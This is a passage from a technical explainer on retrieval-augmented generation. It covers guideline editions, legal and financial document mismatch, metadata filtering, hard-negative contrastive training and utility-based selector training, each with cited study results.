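Excerpts also caused some errors. One patient had Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, with a draining fistula (an abnormal channel to the skin). The excerpt covered only tests, so the model left out the antibiotics recommended in the treatment section. A Gemini model categorized all these errors and no clinician checked its work, so the percentages are approximate.

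### Finding the right document and using it

The strongest model found the right guideline title for 97.3% of the scenarios about treatment, 88.8% of those about tests and 88.0% of those about complications, but only 56.1% of those about diagnosis. Guideline titles name diseases, and a scenario about an undiagnosed patient does not say which disease to look for.

Letting the model choose more documents helped it find the source document more often but improved its plans much less. When limited to one document, the strongest model picked the source 58.3% of the time, and 87.0% of its plans were adherent. With up to five documents, it found the source in about 83% of scenarios on average, but adherence was only about 89%. Most of the improvement came with the first three documents. With a limit of nine, the model chose 6.2 on average, and precision (the share of chosen documents that were the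 source) fell to 19.2%.

Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this levelling-off largely to competing text from the extra documents. Another likely cause is that the model wrote adherent plans for 83.1% of scenarios without any documents, so a missing guideline often did not affect adherence. For both reasons, a developer who measures only how often the right guideline appears in the prompt will overestimate the benefit of a longer list.

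### Old editions and other countries' rules

The same team built two more tests in which the correct answer depends on the edition. One has 630 scenarios from the 140 American topics with substantive recent changes. The other has 731 pairs of scenarios, each with an American and an international version of the same patient. The models received the correct edition, the wrong edition, web search results or nothing. The table gives averages over the seven models, some of them calculated by adding the reported changes to the reported averages.

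| Documents supplied | Recently changed US guidance | US patients | International patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search results | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| Correct edition | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Wrong edition | Lower than with none | Lower than with none | Lower than with none |

Retrieving the wrong edition of a guideline can do more harm than retrieving nothing. The current edition added 15.0 points on recently changed guidance. The old edition pushed every model well below its score with no document, and the wrong region's edition also left every model below that score.

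These tests measure the damage when the edition matters but not how often it matters, because the researchers designed each scenario around a difference between two editions. For instance, they gave a patient a risk score between the old threshold and the new one. About half of the revised documents had no substantive clinical change, so using the old edition of those would usually do no harm.

Both the gain and the loss occur because these models tend to follow the text in the prompt, whether it comes from an old edition or a new one. A generator that relied more on what it learned in training might be less affected by old guidance, but it would also be less likely to use an update that contradicts that training. Keeping the wrong edition out of the prompt avoids this trade-off.

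Web search was a weak substitute for the right document. It helped with recent changes and international patients but slightly lowered scores for American patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues explain that a single round of searching can miss recent revisions or bring in older and American sources. Without the right guideline, models sometimes used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number, while applying criteria more typical of the United States. A British doctor can therefore mistake such an answer for one based on British guidance.

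Even with the matching edition, 23% of the plans for international patients did not follow the guidelines. The models received full documents in these tests, so they still had to find the rule for each patient among the rules for other patients. The researchers also supplied only one edition at a time. A real search may return both, and these results do not show which one a model would follow.

### When a past case is evidence

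Some systems search hospital records for patients who resemble the one being treated. *MED-COPILOT* (Chen, Patil and colleagues, 2026) combines similar cases with clinical guidelines. Its library has 36,000 cases, half from MIMIC-IV, a database of real intensive-care records, and half from Synthea, a program that simulates patients. The team rewrote every case in the same format, with sections for what the patient reported, what the staff measured, their assessment and their plan.

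To find a match, the system combines two scores. A keyword score compares diagnoses, other conditions and key treatments, and gives more weight to clinically important terms. An embedding score compares the overall course of the illness, so that two records can match even if their wording differs. A common way to combine such scores is:

match = λ × keyword score + (1 − λ) × embedding score

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues chose its value on 100 cases and then kept it fixed.

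This kind of score can miss the most important difference between records. The invented patient from earlier has atrial fibrillation and severe kidney disease, is over 75, and needs an anticoagulant. Suppose one past record shares those four facts and adds a mechanical heart valve, while another shares them and adds cataracts. If the keyword score is the number of shared facts divided by the number of distinct facts in the two records being compared, both past records score 4/5, or 0.8, but only the valve changes which anticoagulant is safe. Weighting the valve more heavily would help with this question, but it would distort a search about an eye operation, where the cataracts matter more.

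For guidelines, the system uses GraphRAG, a method that stores facts as a network of linked items. Chen and colleagues processed 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE. They extracted diseases, drugs and procedures, along with links such as "is a treatment for" or "must not be combined with" and conditions such as age limits. A user can switch off either the guidelines or the past cases.

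The next table shows what each source added for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. MedQA and the clinical part of MMLU are collections of exam questions. The last column compares the model's plans with those in real hospital notes using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Evidence supplied | MedQA | MMLU clinical | Overlap with real plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 86.8% | 0.144 |
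| Similar patients | 85.1% | 91.4% | 0.159 |
| Guidelines | 87.0% | 95.2% | 0.258 |
| Both | 91.2% | 97.1% | 0.291 |

Guidelines helped more than past cases on every measure. Past cases alone added only half a point on MedQA, but they added 4.2 points when the model already had the guidelines. Combining the two looks promising, but this result doesn't show that the system found patients who were similar in the right respects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no reference dataset exists for checking that. The hospital notes in the test also came from the same database as half of the library, so some of the overlap may reflect shared writing habits.

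A past patient's record shows what doctors did and sometimes what happened next, but not whether another treatment would have worked better or whether the doctors followed the guidance of the time. A group of past patients is useful evidence when they match the new patient on the facts that affect the decision, their outcomes are known, and there are enough of them to compare treatments. A single record that only resembles the new case is better used to prompt questions, such as whether the new patient also has an artificial valve.

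Courts treat past cases differently, because a decision can itself be the rule. Whether it governs a new dispute depends on which court gave it, whether a later court has overturned it, and which facts the judges relied on. Similar wording is a poor guide to any of these. In the 1930s, the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Australia, held a maker of woollen underwear liable to a buyer who developed a skin disease. The judges relied on a British decision about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Descriptions of the two sets of facts share almost no words, but the principle that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the consumer applied to both. Conversely, a foreign judgment on nearly identical facts may not be binding.

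### The right clause from the wrong contract

Contracts are a harder test for similarity because lawyers reuse standard wording. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often a retriever takes passages from the wrong document. They call this document-level retrieval mismatch (DRM):

DRM = passages from other documents / all passages retrieved

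If nine of the top ten passages come from the wrong contracts, the DRM is 90%. On a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, a standard retriever had a DRM above 95%. Choosing passages at random would give about 99.7% if the agreements were equally long, so the retriever did only modestly better than chance.

One question was whether an agreement with a company called Evelozcity allowed the recipient to develop similar information independently. The answer is in a clause that exempts such information from the duty of secrecy, but the retriever returned the heading of an agreement from a different company, ROI Corporation. A passage from the middle of a contract often doesn't name the parties, so the clause may contain nothing that connects it to Evelozcity once the system has split up the contract.

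Reuter and colleagues restore that connection with a method called summary-augmented chunking. A language model writes a summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the system adds it to the start of every passage from that document before computing the vectors. The summary for the Evelozcity agreement includes the company's name and the fact that the contract protects information shared during a meeting. With the summary added, the top result was the correct clause. The method needs no training and only one extra model call per document.

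Across four collections covering general contracts, merger agreements, non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the DRM, the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. With the team's preferred settings, it still averaged 19.3%. The system found 41.8% of the text needed to answer the questions, and only 11.0% of the text it retrieved was needed. The averages include lists of up to 64 passages. A short contract may not contain that many, so some mismatch is unavoidable in the longest lists.

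Passage length also affected the result. With 800-character passages instead of 500, the average DRM rose to 35.0%, possibly because the summary then made up a smaller share of the text. With 200-character passages, the DRM was 20.7%, but the system found only 23.4% of the necessary text.

More detailed summaries did not help. Two legal experts helped write instructions for summaries that recorded what distinguishes one contract from another, such as the parties, the exclusions and the governing law. For the Evelozcity question, retrieval with these summaries found the right contract but returned its introduction instead of the relevant clause. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a detailed summary may dominate the vector, so the passage's own content counts for less.

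Adding word matching had a similar effect. When it supplied 75% of the score, the average DRM fell slightly, from 19.3% to 18.2%, but the share of necessary text the system found fell from 41.8% to 36.6%. It may therefore be better to choose the document by the names and dates that identify it, and then search within it for the clause by meaning, than to combine both tasks in a single score.

These experiments measured only retrieval, so they do not show how many final answers the summaries would correct. Reuter and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that legal RAG systems still invent a considerable amount of content, particularly when retrieval works badly. One of these studies is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), an audit of leading AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford.

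### Correct numbers from the wrong filing

In finance, a system can give the correct answer even when it has retrieved the wrong passage. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that similar facts recur across sections of a company's filing, across years, and across comparable companies. An annual report, for example, usually repeats the previous year's revenue for comparison. A system might take the right number from a passage about the wrong period or company, and a test that checks only the number would count this as a success. *FinRank* therefore requires systems to find the evidence for the intended company, period and context.

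Sugue (2026) reports in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* that Seekr, an AI vendor, asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to test how similar statements affect answers.

| Statements available | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct statement only | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
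| Search across all statements (accuracy on answered questions) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from retrieving the wrong statement. When the correct statement was present along with others, Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and found that the models sometimes had the right statement but relied on one from another year.

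The smaller drops are uncertain because the test had only 80 questions, and a vendor has a commercial interest in showing such problems. Both models also date from 2024. The much larger drop with full retrieval is harder to dismiss and fits the result for non-disclosure agreements. In both tests, the documents differed mainly in a few identifying details, and the search often chose the wrong one.

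### What rules about date, place and authority can settle

Many of these errors do not require a trained selector. If a collection stores metadata, meaning labels such as the issuer, country and dates of each document, a simple rule can exclude documents that cannot apply. For a question about events at time t in a given place, the rule might keep a passage only if:

valid from ≤ t < valid until, and the document covers that place, and its issuer has authority there

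The correct value of t depends on the question. It is today's date for a doctor treating a patient now but usually an earlier date for a lawyer, so a rule that always prefers the newest version would sometimes choose the wrong version. For an analyst, it is the reporting period, which may differ from the year the company published the filing.

It also matters when the system applies the rule. If it retrieves 20 passages with a DRM of 95% and then discards those from the wrong contracts, only one passage is left on average. If it searches only the right contract from the start, all 20 can come from that contract, provided it is long enough. The similarity search then only has to find the relevant clause in a document that is known to apply, which is a smaller task and one it is better suited to.

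The next table applies such rules to the examples in this section.

| Deciding fact | Example | Can a metadata rule settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edition | Risk threshold of 10% or 7.5% | Yes, if the collection records when each edition was in force |
| Country | Statins for low-risk patients with diabetes | Yes, if the system has the patient's location |
| Party or year | Evelozcity's contract, a Treasury statement | Yes, if the question identifies them |
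| Court | A foreign judgment on similar facts | In part, because the court's authority doesn't show which facts matter |
| Patient subgroup | Back pain with measurable weakness | Only if each passage has a label for its subgroup |
| Patient history | A heart valve, a prescribing cascade | Rarely |

Strict rules can also remove documents that the user needs. The collection of Bergamaschi and colleagues has international editions for only 82 of its 354 topics, and those are topics on which regional recommendations differ. A rule that admitted only international editions for a British patient would leave nothing on the other 272, where the American document may be adequate. A better rule would prefer the local edition and use another one with a warning if there is none. Similarly, when an update replaces one chapter of a guideline, the date rule should exclude only the old version of that chapter.

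Authority is harder to reduce to a label. Chen and colleagues' library contains guidelines from NICE and the World Health Organization, which could both be current and on topic but recommend different things. A hospital can give NICE priority for its patients, but someone with clinical responsibility has to make that choice before a program can apply it. Courts have a more explicit hierarchy, which makes it easier to record whether one court's rulings bind another. But a ruling may lose its force on one point and keep it on the rest, so a single label for the whole judgment may be wrong.

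Developers can extend these rules to some differences between patients by labelling passages with conditions such as age, pregnancy or kidney function. The links that Chen and colleagues extracted from guidelines already include age limits and contraindications. But assigning these labels requires more judgement than recording a publication date, and Chen and colleagues warn that turning guideline text into structured relations can lose context. A rule that relies on a wrong or incomplete label will exclude the right passage for every patient who meets that condition.

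## Training a retriever on look-alike documents

Developers can use examples to teach a retriever some distinctions that are hard to record as labels. In contrastive training, they give the model a question, one relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, and adjust the model so that the relevant passage scores higher and the others lower.

Training on medical text alone does not teach a model this skill. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) tested clinical language models trained on large amounts of biomedical text but without contrastive training. In retrieval, they scored only about 0.13 to 0.17 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives credit for relevant passages in the top ten results, and more credit for those ranked higher.

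### One training step

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. The usual formula is:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity score of the relevant passage, and the sum covers every passage in the example, including the relevant one. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how much small differences in score affect the loss. The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, so the loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1.

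Suppose that τ is 0.05 and the example has three passages.

| Passage | Score s | s/τ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.80 | 16.0 | 0.599 |
| Look-alike | 0.78 | 15.6 | 0.401 |
| Random | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.000004 |

The loss is −log 0.599, or about 0.51. Training pushes down an irrelevant passage's score in proportion to the gradient, which is the passage's share divided by τ. The gradient is about 8 for the look-alike and 0.00007 for the random passage, so training pushes the look-alike down roughly 100,000 times as hard. Without the look-alike, the loss would be about 0.000006 and the model would learn almost nothing from the example. Even a thousand random passages with scores of 0.20 would raise the loss only to 0.006.

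The low temperature causes much of this difference. With τ = 1, the look-alike's share would be 0.39 and the random passage's 0.22, so much of the training would go toward lowering the score of the random passage, which the model already ranks far below the right one.

### Finding look-alikes

Training handles questions in batches, so each question can use the other questions' relevant passages as irrelevant ones. This takes little extra computation because the computer has already processed those passages. These in-batch negatives are close to random, so developers usually add hard negatives.

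*Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) compares the main sources of negatives, the non-relevant passages used in training, on MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions. The score is the average of 1/rank for the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten. In-batch negatives gave 0.261, and adding look-alikes from BM25 word matching raised this to 0.299. A method called ANCE reached 0.330 by periodically searching the collection with the model being trained and using high-ranking passages that nobody had labelled relevant as negatives.

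Repeatedly encoding a large collection takes a lot of compute, so most developers of leading models search for negatives once, before training, with an existing retriever. In *NV-Retriever*, Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of retriever matters by training the same model several times, each time with four negatives per question from a different source. Across three question-answering collections, average nDCG@10 was 0.581 with negatives from the best embedding model, 0.525 with random negatives and 0.500 with negatives from BM25.

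The BM25 result conflicts with the MS MARCO figures and with the results of Karpukhin and colleagues, who improved their retriever with BM25 look-alikes. The model may learn to give shared words too little weight because these negatives share many words with the question. That would be harmful in medicine, where an exact drug name often matters.

Language models can also write hard negatives. In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025), GPT-4o checks 40 candidates per question and removes the relevant ones. If fewer than 30 remain, a language model writes new ones to reach 30. For a guideline, a developer could ask the model to copy the right passage but change "severe kidney disease" to "normal kidney function". This would isolate the condition that determines relevance, although the retriever might learn to recognise the style of generated text instead.

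If the correct answer is known, one can search for passages related to the question but not to the answer. Amiraz and colleagues did this by subtracting the answer's vector from the question's vector before searching.

*Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) warns that a model whose negative examples are all near-misses may fail to learn what a match looks like in general, and recommends mixing in easier ones.

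### When the look-alike is relevant

The main danger is a false negative, a passage that contains the answer but that training treats as irrelevant. Annotators usually label only one or two passages per question, so a search for look-alikes also finds many relevant passages that nobody labelled. The loss penalises these passages most when the retriever has correctly scored them highly. If an unlabelled relevant passage scoring 0.85 replaced the look-alike in the example above, its share would be 0.73, and training would push it down harder than it pushed the look-alike.

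False negatives are common. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate from work on RocketQA, an earlier retriever, that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages in MS MARCO were relevant. Moreira and colleagues used a language model to judge their unfiltered negatives and estimated that 38.8% were false negatives for Google queries and 47% for Stack Exchange questions.

A simple remedy is to discard any candidate that scores too close to the known relevant passage. Moreira and colleagues tested several cut-offs, and the best kept a candidate only if:

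candidate's score < 0.95 × relevant passage's score

This cut false negatives by 57% for the Google queries and 50% for Stack Exchange. In a larger experiment on 15 collections, average nDCG@10 was 0.514 with unfiltered negatives, 0.558 with a fixed cut-off of 0.7, and 0.606 with the 95% rule. On a collection about COVID-19 research, the 95% rule raised the score from 0.542 to 0.865. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still uses the rule, applying it to images of document pages.

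A more expensive remedy is to have a language model read the candidates. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o mini to screen each question's negatives and GPT-4o to recheck the flagged questions. They found at least one false negative for 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO questions (67%, although the paper's text gives 56%). They then relabeled those passages as relevant.

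Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, added another step. Their language model first copies from each passage the sentence that answers the question, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these extracts. Passages whose extracts rank above the one from the known relevant passage become relevant examples. The method removes passages with lower-ranked extracts from the training set and keeps those with no extract as negatives.

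The next table compares the remedies on 16 general collections, using the same small retriever, E5-base.

| Treatment of the negatives | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.508 |
| 95% rule | 0.511 |
| Thakur and colleagues: remove false negatives | 0.511 |
| Thakur and colleagues: relabel them as relevant | 0.515 |
| Choi and colleagues, 32-billion-parameter judge | 0.521 |
| Choi and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter judge | 0.501 |

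These gains are much smaller than those Moreira and colleagues reported, probably because their baseline used the highest-scoring candidates unfiltered, while the comparison here started from a published training set. When the 8-billion-parameter judge cleaned the data, the retriever performed worse than it did with no cleaning. That judge relabelled or removed seven in ten negatives, compared with about four in ten for the larger judge.

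Even good AI judges agree only moderately with people. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.39 against human labels in Thakur and colleagues' test, and the best judge in Choi and colleagues' test scored 0.37.

### Cleaning can remove the most useful examples

In medicine and law, these remedies can discard the look-alikes that a retriever most needs to be trained on. In the invented question about a patient with severe kidney disease, the retriever gave the right passage a score of 0.86, and the 95% rule would set the cut-off at 0.817. All three distractors scored above the cut-off, so none would become a training example.

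Choi and colleagues' method would probably discard the old edition too. The old passage answers the question, but with a dose that is no longer correct. The ranking instructions place an extract that disagrees with the known relevant passage below that passage, and the method then removes the old passage from training. This is sensible for web questions, where a second answer may be just as good, but the retriever should learn to reject an outdated dose.

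One of GPT-4o's mistakes in the work of Thakur and colleagues shows a related problem. The question was which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, was about food, and GPT-4o marked a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as relevant. The passage was on the right topic but about the wrong magazine, much like a guideline for the wrong patient group.

Checking candidates against a known correct answer, as Amiraz and colleagues did, avoids some of this. A passage with the old dose does not give the correct answer, so it stays in the training set as a negative, however similar it looks. Another option is to label each passage by whether the generator answers correctly after reading it.

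Keeping a guideline's old edition as a negative may still not help much. If the two editions differ only in the dose, the retriever can separate them only by learning to prefer one number, and that preference becomes wrong when the dose next changes. A rule that selects the newest edition by date is better suited to this problem. Contrastive training is more useful when the text contains the deciding fact, such as whether a dose is for normal or reduced kidney function, because the model can learn to compare that fact with the question.

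### What PubMed clicks teach

Medical experts' labels are expensive, so *MedCPT* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead trained a model on clicks from three years of searches on PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical research. Removing searches for particular authors or journals left 87 million different queries and 255 million pairs of a query and a clicked article.

The retriever learned from all these pairs with in-batch negatives. Each pair's weight was proportional to log₂(clicks + 1), so an article with 1,023 clicks counted only ten times as much as an article with one click. The reranker learned from 18.3 million pairs with longer, harder queries. Its negatives were unclicked articles from the retriever's results, so only the reranker trained on look-alikes.

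This table shows nDCG@10 on biomedical test collections, with the average over five.

| System | COVID-19 research | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.454 |
| MedCPT retriever alone | 0.697 | 0.332 | 0.443 |
| MedCPT retriever and reranker | 0.709 | 0.553 | 0.510 |

The underlying language model scored 0.059 on the COVID-19 collection before contrastive training, so training on clicks improved the retriever a great deal. Even so, the retriever did slightly worse on average than plain word matching until the reranker was added. Part of the reranker's benefit comes from processing the question and article together, so these results do not isolate the value of training on look-alikes. The retriever also confuses similar names. Jin and colleagues report that a search for the gene MAP3K3 can return articles that mention only MAP3K7.

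Clicks are a poor guide to whether a document applies to a patient. About nine in ten of the queries were simple keyword searches, which rarely describe a person's age, kidney function or earlier treatment. A click shows that someone found a title interesting enough to open. A researcher tracing the history of a treatment may click on outdated trials, and the training data doesn't distinguish those clicks from a doctor's. An unclicked article may also be relevant, so the reranker can be trained on relevant articles as negatives.

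Developers nevertheless use MedCPT to search for clinical guidance. *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models* uses it, without further training, to search several collections, including 35,733 guideline articles from bodies such as NICE and the World Health Organization. A model trained on clicks can find the guidelines on a disease, but it has not been trained to identify which country's guideline applies to the patient.

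### Results in medicine and law

In a recent medical experiment, training on look-alikes gave no overall improvement. *MMed-Bench-IR* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) trained a general multilingual retriever on 137,000 medical examples in six languages. One version used random negatives, and another used 15 look-alikes per question, found by an earlier version of the retriever. Both were tested on matching exam questions to medical concepts, telling similar concepts apart (such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes), and finding research evidence for a question. Each task was scored separately from 0 to 1.

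| Training | Matching concepts | Telling concepts apart | Finding evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 0.344 | 0.432 | 0.264 | 0.347 |
| Random negatives | 0.388 | 0.454 | 0.267 | 0.369 |
| Look-alikes | 0.370 | 0.459 | 0.265 | 0.364 |

Look-alikes raised the score on the task that most resembles rejecting distractors by 0.005, which is less than the margin of error. They lowered the score for matching concepts by 0.018. Neither kind of training measurably changed the score for finding evidence, the task closest to what a RAG system does. Adding an off-the-shelf reranker to the untrained retriever worked as well overall, with an average of 0.371, and raised the evidence score to 0.294.

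This is one experiment, and much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from translation between languages. Lee and colleagues also applied the 95% rule when choosing look-alikes, which may have removed the most confusable ones. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that look-alikes will help in medicine if they help with web searches.

Much of the benefit of specialised training may come simply from seeing examples of the task. In *RuleRAG*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever on general-knowledge questions using only in-batch negatives. On one of their tests, the share of questions with the answer in the top ten results rose from 14.1% to 38.4%, and to 45.1% when the retriever also received a rule about what kind of fact to look for.

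Thakur and colleagues measured how relabelling false negatives among the look-alike documents affects retrieval in law and other specialist fields. They trained two retrievers on seven collections, none of them legal. The table gives nDCG@10 in the specialist fields before and after relabelling.

| Test field | E5-base: before | E5-base: after | Qwen2.5 7B: before | Qwen2.5 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
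| Law | 0.117 | 0.138 | 0.115 | 0.133 |
| Healthcare | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.479 | 0.494 |
| Finance | 0.401 | 0.440 | 0.391 | 0.418 |

Both retrievers improved by about a sixth in law, but from a very low base. Language models generated these tests, so the scores may not match performance on lawyers' own questions. In healthcare, one retriever did not change and the other improved slightly. Since the training data contained no legal collection, the experiment shows the value of correct labels rather than legal look-alikes.

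### Searching against a rival diagnosis

A system can also steer away from look-alikes during the search, without retraining the retriever. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called contrastive hypothesis retrieval. It imitates differential diagnosis, in which a doctor considers similar conditions that could explain the symptoms and rules them out.

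A large language model reads the question and writes two short texts. One, H⁺, describes the likely correct answer, and the other, H⁻, describes the most plausible wrong one. The system then scores each passage d by its similarity to both:

score(d) = sim(d, H⁺) − λ × sim(d, H⁻)

With λ = 1, a passage with a similarity of 0.80 to the likely answer and 0.75 to the rival scores 0.05, while one with similarities of 0.72 and 0.50 scores 0.22. The second passage ranks higher because it fits the likely answer much better than it fits the rival. For retrievers that use vectors of length 1, this scoring is the same as searching with the vector H⁺ − λH⁻, so the stored passage vectors do not change.

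In one test question, a man with a tremor, stiffness and a shuffling walk improves after taking an antiviral drug, and the task is to name the drug. The answer is amantadine, which also treats Parkinson's disease. A search with H⁺ alone returned case reports, mostly about drugs that had caused similar symptoms, and the generator chose another antiviral, ribavirin. Subtracting H⁻, which described a viral brain infection, brought up passages about amantadine, and the generator answered correctly.

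Kim and colleagues tested the method on three sets of medical questions, with MedCPT retrieving five passages from a collection of 5.8 million. They compared it with ordinary search and with HyDE, which searches for passages similar to hypothetical answers but subtracts nothing. The table shows average accuracy with λ = 1.

| Generator | Ordinary search | HyDE | Contrastive hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
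| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 47.7% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0% | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 54.7% | 68.1% |

The gain did not depend on MedCPT. With BM25 and Llama 3, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 58.9%.

These gains are large but hard to interpret. The model that writes the hypotheses has 72 billion parameters, about eight to ten times as many as the generators, and it is given the multiple-choice options. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's guess at the answer, which shapes the evidence the smaller model receives. This cannot easily explain the method's lead over HyDE, which used the same large model.

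The baselines were also weak. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama 3 with ordinary search scored 41.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test the generators without documents, so their results do not show whether retrieval with this method is better than no retrieval.

The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. One question concerned IL-4, a signalling protein involved in allergies, and the rival hypothesis described the closely related protein IL-13. Research papers often discuss the two together, so penalising passages about IL-13 also penalised passages about IL-4, and the generator gave the wrong answer. Such overlap accounted for about 23% of the failures.

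Kim and colleagues therefore tested versions that reduce the penalty when the hypotheses are similar. The simplest sets λ = 1 − c, where c is the cosine similarity between H⁺ and H⁻, with a minimum of zero. If c is 0.9, the penalty falls to a tenth of its full strength. With Llama 3 and MedCPT, this version raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 59.1%, and one with a smoother curve reached 59.8%.

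The same adjustment limits how far the method can lower the ranking of inapplicable guidelines. If H⁺ described the current dose for severe kidney disease and H⁻ the previous edition's dose, the two texts would be almost identical, so the penalty would nearly vanish and both editions would rank about as before. The method also needs a good rival answer. In these tests it could choose one from the answer options, but a doctor's question usually comes without any.

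## Training the selector on whether the model answers correctly

Contrastive training needs passages labeled for relevance, and those labels usually record whether a passage is on topic or contains the answer. Developers can instead have the generator answer a question with a candidate passage in its prompt, and train the selector to prefer passages that lead to correct answers. This requires questions with known answers but no passage labels.

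Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define a passage's utility for a particular model as:

utility = accuracy with the passage − accuracy with no passage

Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, so a passage has positive utility only if the model answers incorrectly without it and correctly with it. The researchers applied this test to four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On two sets of search-engine queries, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as correct evidence had positive utility for a given model. In some of the other cases, the model answered correctly without the passage, and in others it answered incorrectly even though the passage contained the answer.

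On Google queries, one of the models, Qwen3 8B, answered 24.7% of the questions correctly with no passages, 58.4% with the retriever's top 20, and 67.3% with the human-labelled passages. It reached 74.6% when the researchers gave it only the useful passages from the top 20. No real selector could match that last figure, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the passages. Still, the 16-point gain over the full top 20 comes entirely from leaving passages out.

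### Why choosing a fixed number of documents blocks learning

A network learns from gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each of its internal numbers would change the result. Choosing the top-k documents breaks this process.

Suppose a selector gives documents A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. The generator's chance of a correct answer is 0.2 with A, 0.6 with B and 0.2 with C. If the system passes on only the top document, the generator reads A. Raising B's score from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change which document the generator reads, so the gradient for B's score is zero. Once B's score passes 2, B replaces A and the chance of a correct answer jumps to 0.6, but the zero gradient gives the selector no signal to raise B's score.

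Passing on more documents solves only part of the problem. If the generator reads A and B separately and the system weights the two predictions by score, training can shift weight from A to B, but C still has no effect. If the system pastes A and B into one prompt, as most do, there are no separate predictions to weight.

The problem grows with the number of candidates. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, built an artificial task in which they knew which three candidates were correct. A selector trained with plain top-3 selection put the best item first 89.0% of the time with 64 candidates, but only 0.6% with 512.

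### Summing over the candidates

One solution is to let every candidate contribute to the prediction. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, convert the scores into probabilities:

p(document | question) = exp(score) / Σ exp(score)

They then take the same weighted sum as the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues. In the example, the combined chance, p(answer | question), is 0.665 × 0.2 + 0.245 × 0.6 + 0.090 × 0.2 = 0.298. Training raises the logarithm of this number, and the gradient on each document's score is:

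[p(answer | question, document) / p(answer | question) − 1] × p(document | question)

A document's score therefore rises if the generator does better with it than the weighted average, and falls otherwise.

| Document | Score | Selector's probability | Chance of correct answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.2 | −0.22 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.6 | +0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.2 | −0.03 |

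Adding these gradients to the scores once would raise the combined chance from 0.298 to about 0.334.

Training compares each document only with the other candidates, so it can promote one that makes the generator less accurate. If the generator would be right 80% of the time with no document, all three documents lower its accuracy, but training still promotes B. Guu and colleagues add an empty "null document" to the candidates, so training can credit it when a question needs no retrieval.

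REALM learned from ordinary text with names and dates blanked out, so it needed no labelled questions at this stage. If a blank stands for the object at the top of a pyramid, a passage about the "pyramidion" makes the right word more likely, so training raises that passage's score. The researchers excluded the page each sentence came from, because the retriever could otherwise learn to look for exact copies of the sentence.

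A sum over millions of documents would take too long, so REALM includes only the highest-scoring ones. The others get no gradient, as before, but the system recomputes its document vectors every few hundred steps, which lets new documents enter the list. Training can also stall at the start if the first documents retrieved are unrelated to the text, because the generator learns to ignore them and the retriever then gets no useful signal. Guu and colleagues avoid this by first training the retriever on the simpler task of matching sentences to the documents they came from.

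Lewis and colleagues also tested a version that takes the weighted sum separately for each token of the answer:

p(answer | question) ≈ Π Σ p(document | question) × p(next token | question, document, earlier tokens)

Suppose two equally weighted documents cover different halves of a two-token answer. Each gives a probability of 0.9 to the token it covers and 0.1 to the other. Summing over the documents once for the whole answer gives 0.09, while summing over them at each token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The token-by-token method suits questions whose answers draw on several documents, but in medicine it could also combine a drug from one guideline with a dose from another.

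### Matching the generator's probabilities

REALM trains the generator together with the retriever, which is impossible if the generator is a commercial model that developers can reach only through an online service. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, leave the generator unchanged and use only the probability it gives to the correct answer. They turn these probabilities into a target for the selector:

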